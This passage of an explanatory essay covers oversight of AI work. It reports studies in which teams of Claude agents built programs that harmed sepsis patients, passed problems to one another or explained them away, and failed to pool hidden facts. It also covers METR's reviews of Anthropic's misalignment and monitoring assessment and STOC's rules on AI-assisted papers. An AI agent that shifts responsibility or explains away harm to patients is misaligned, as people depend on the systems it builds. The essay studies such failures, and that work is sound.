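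On a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents at keeping out misinformation, at three points. The other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than their single agents. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone, or even by testing a team on a different task.

The records of what the agents did suggest that nobody took responsibility, rather than that a team weighed lives against money and deliberately chose to save money. Psychologists call people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it "diffusion of responsibility". To measure this, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the record of every agent's work. It noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had seen that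 the program would harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. It also noted when an agent passed the problem to someone else or explained it away. It had to support every "yes" with a quote from the record. The researchers told it beforehand how well each program had done, which could have influenced what it looked for, although they instructed it not to reason backwards from the result.

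With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. Averaged over the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank to four points, so these behaviours account for 84% of it. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which teams would run a test. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

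Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having the coders review each other and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the complete system. One likely reason these didn't work is that a reviewer still had one coder's piece to approve or send back, like the 20 code reviewers. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the system's safety didn't reliably work either. Each could presumably still expect another coder to deal with a problem. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task.

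Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out what the complete system had to do to be safe and also put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both measures did about as well as single agents. The safety lead alone worked for three of the five models. The document alone helped only modestly and unevenly. It seems to have made each coder more cautious about their own piece, but it didn't make agents test or notice more.

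The researchers found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. In those teams, an independent ethics lead filled the safety lead's role. The study covers only Claude models, so teams built from other companies' models might behave differently.

The safety lead has the authority to change any part of the system, which no reviewer in the study had. The lead of a team writing the 40,000-line program could send a deletion request as a logged-out visitor, see the records disappear, and fix either part 4 or part 15. A person who had to approve the program would also know which agent to question.

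### Facts that one agent keeps

The eight coders could all read the shared files, so any of them could have found the problem. In other pipelines, each agent has information that the rest lack. Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado (2025) studied this with hidden profiles, the tests in which students chose the wrong president. They gave 65 such problems to groups of AI agents, testing 15 models. Groups found the right answer 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts found it 80.7% of the time. The agents tended to agree early based on what they all knew, without considering that others might know something they hadn't mentioned.

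More capable models weren't reliably better at this. The models date from 2025. Current ones may do better, but the sepsis results are a reason not to assume so. The agents might do better if each had to list all the information it had before any of them proposed an answer.

### One report and three sets of readers

Some chains of review end with a judgement about the AI models themselves. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It divides the argument that this risk is low into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that monitoring would probably prevent serious harm. The seventh is that the company has considered the threats well enough, a kind of claim that none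 of the 20 code reviewers had to judge. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, and Claude could share blind spots with the models being assessed.

Three sets of readers saw different amounts of the evidence. Anthropic's staff could see the models, the monitoring records and the internal version of the report. Outside reviewers from METR saw the internal version. Anthropic removed some material from the version everyone else saw.

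Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based on the internal report alone. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

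The internal version contained examples that the public version left out, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't change the verdict, since Anthropic and METR both judged the risk to be low, but they changed the reasons for it. The risk may stay low as models improve if good monitoring is keeping it low, but the next model may be dangerous if the risk is low because of limited capabilities. Someone who knew only the verdict couldn't tell which to expect.

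Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions before publication. But they had less access than METR has had at other times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers also got written answers from Anthropic and interviewed its staff, so they could ask about things Anthropic's report didn't mention.

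Outside reviewers can criticize an argument as well as approve it. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the same subject in the August report, this time with extensive private data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

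With more access, METR learned more but could share less of it with the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest. Even with access, neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure what to make of much of the removed evidence, which had several plausible interpretations.

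### Twenty minutes on camera

METR's reviewers at least had to write down their reasons, whereas the person who approves the merged accounts only has to click a button. Some institutions now ask people to show that they understand work they did with AI. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has introduced such a rule for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the rule by saying that AI now makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about talks whose speakers "cannot answer basic questions about their paper".

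STOC lets authors use AI if they disclose any substantial use, but every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the result, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a correct theorem can be rejected because nobody who submitted it could explain it.

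Such a video should expose an author who has hardly read the paper. It may also help authors judge their own understanding, because Rozenblit and Keil's participants found out how little they knew when they had to explain a device. But an author can read out an AI-written script, and the video deadline fell two weeks after the paper deadline, which left time to rehearse. Viewers can't ask follow-up questions, so they can't check whether the author could say what would change if one of the theorem's assumptions were weaker. Only one author has to appear, so the others may not understand the paper. Some people also understand their work but explain it badly, particularly in a second language.

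The video also can't show that the proof is correct. STOC still judges submissions mainly on the paper, and reviewers may use AI to help check it.

Time is another limit. The public list of submissions to STOC held 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 694 hours in total. Split among the 99 members of the programme committee, that would be about seven hours each if one person watched each video, or 21 hours if three did. The rules don't require reviewers to watch, and the organisers expect the videos to be most useful when somebody suspects that the authors don't understand a paper. Live questions would reveal more, but speakers won't face them until June, four months after the committee tells authors its decisions. The organisers call the new rules experiments and plan to keep the ones that work.

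The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories avoid some of these problems, because auditors question people directly and can follow up a weak answer. An auditor could ask the reviewer who approved the merged accounts what happens to an unpaid bill, and would know within a minute whether the reviewer could answer without asking the AI. One good answer would be little evidence that the reviewer understood the rest of the 900 lines, and a company that approves hundreds of changes a day couldn't ask about all of them. But if it picked a few approvals at random each day and asked several questions about each, reviewers would have a reason to read more than the summary.
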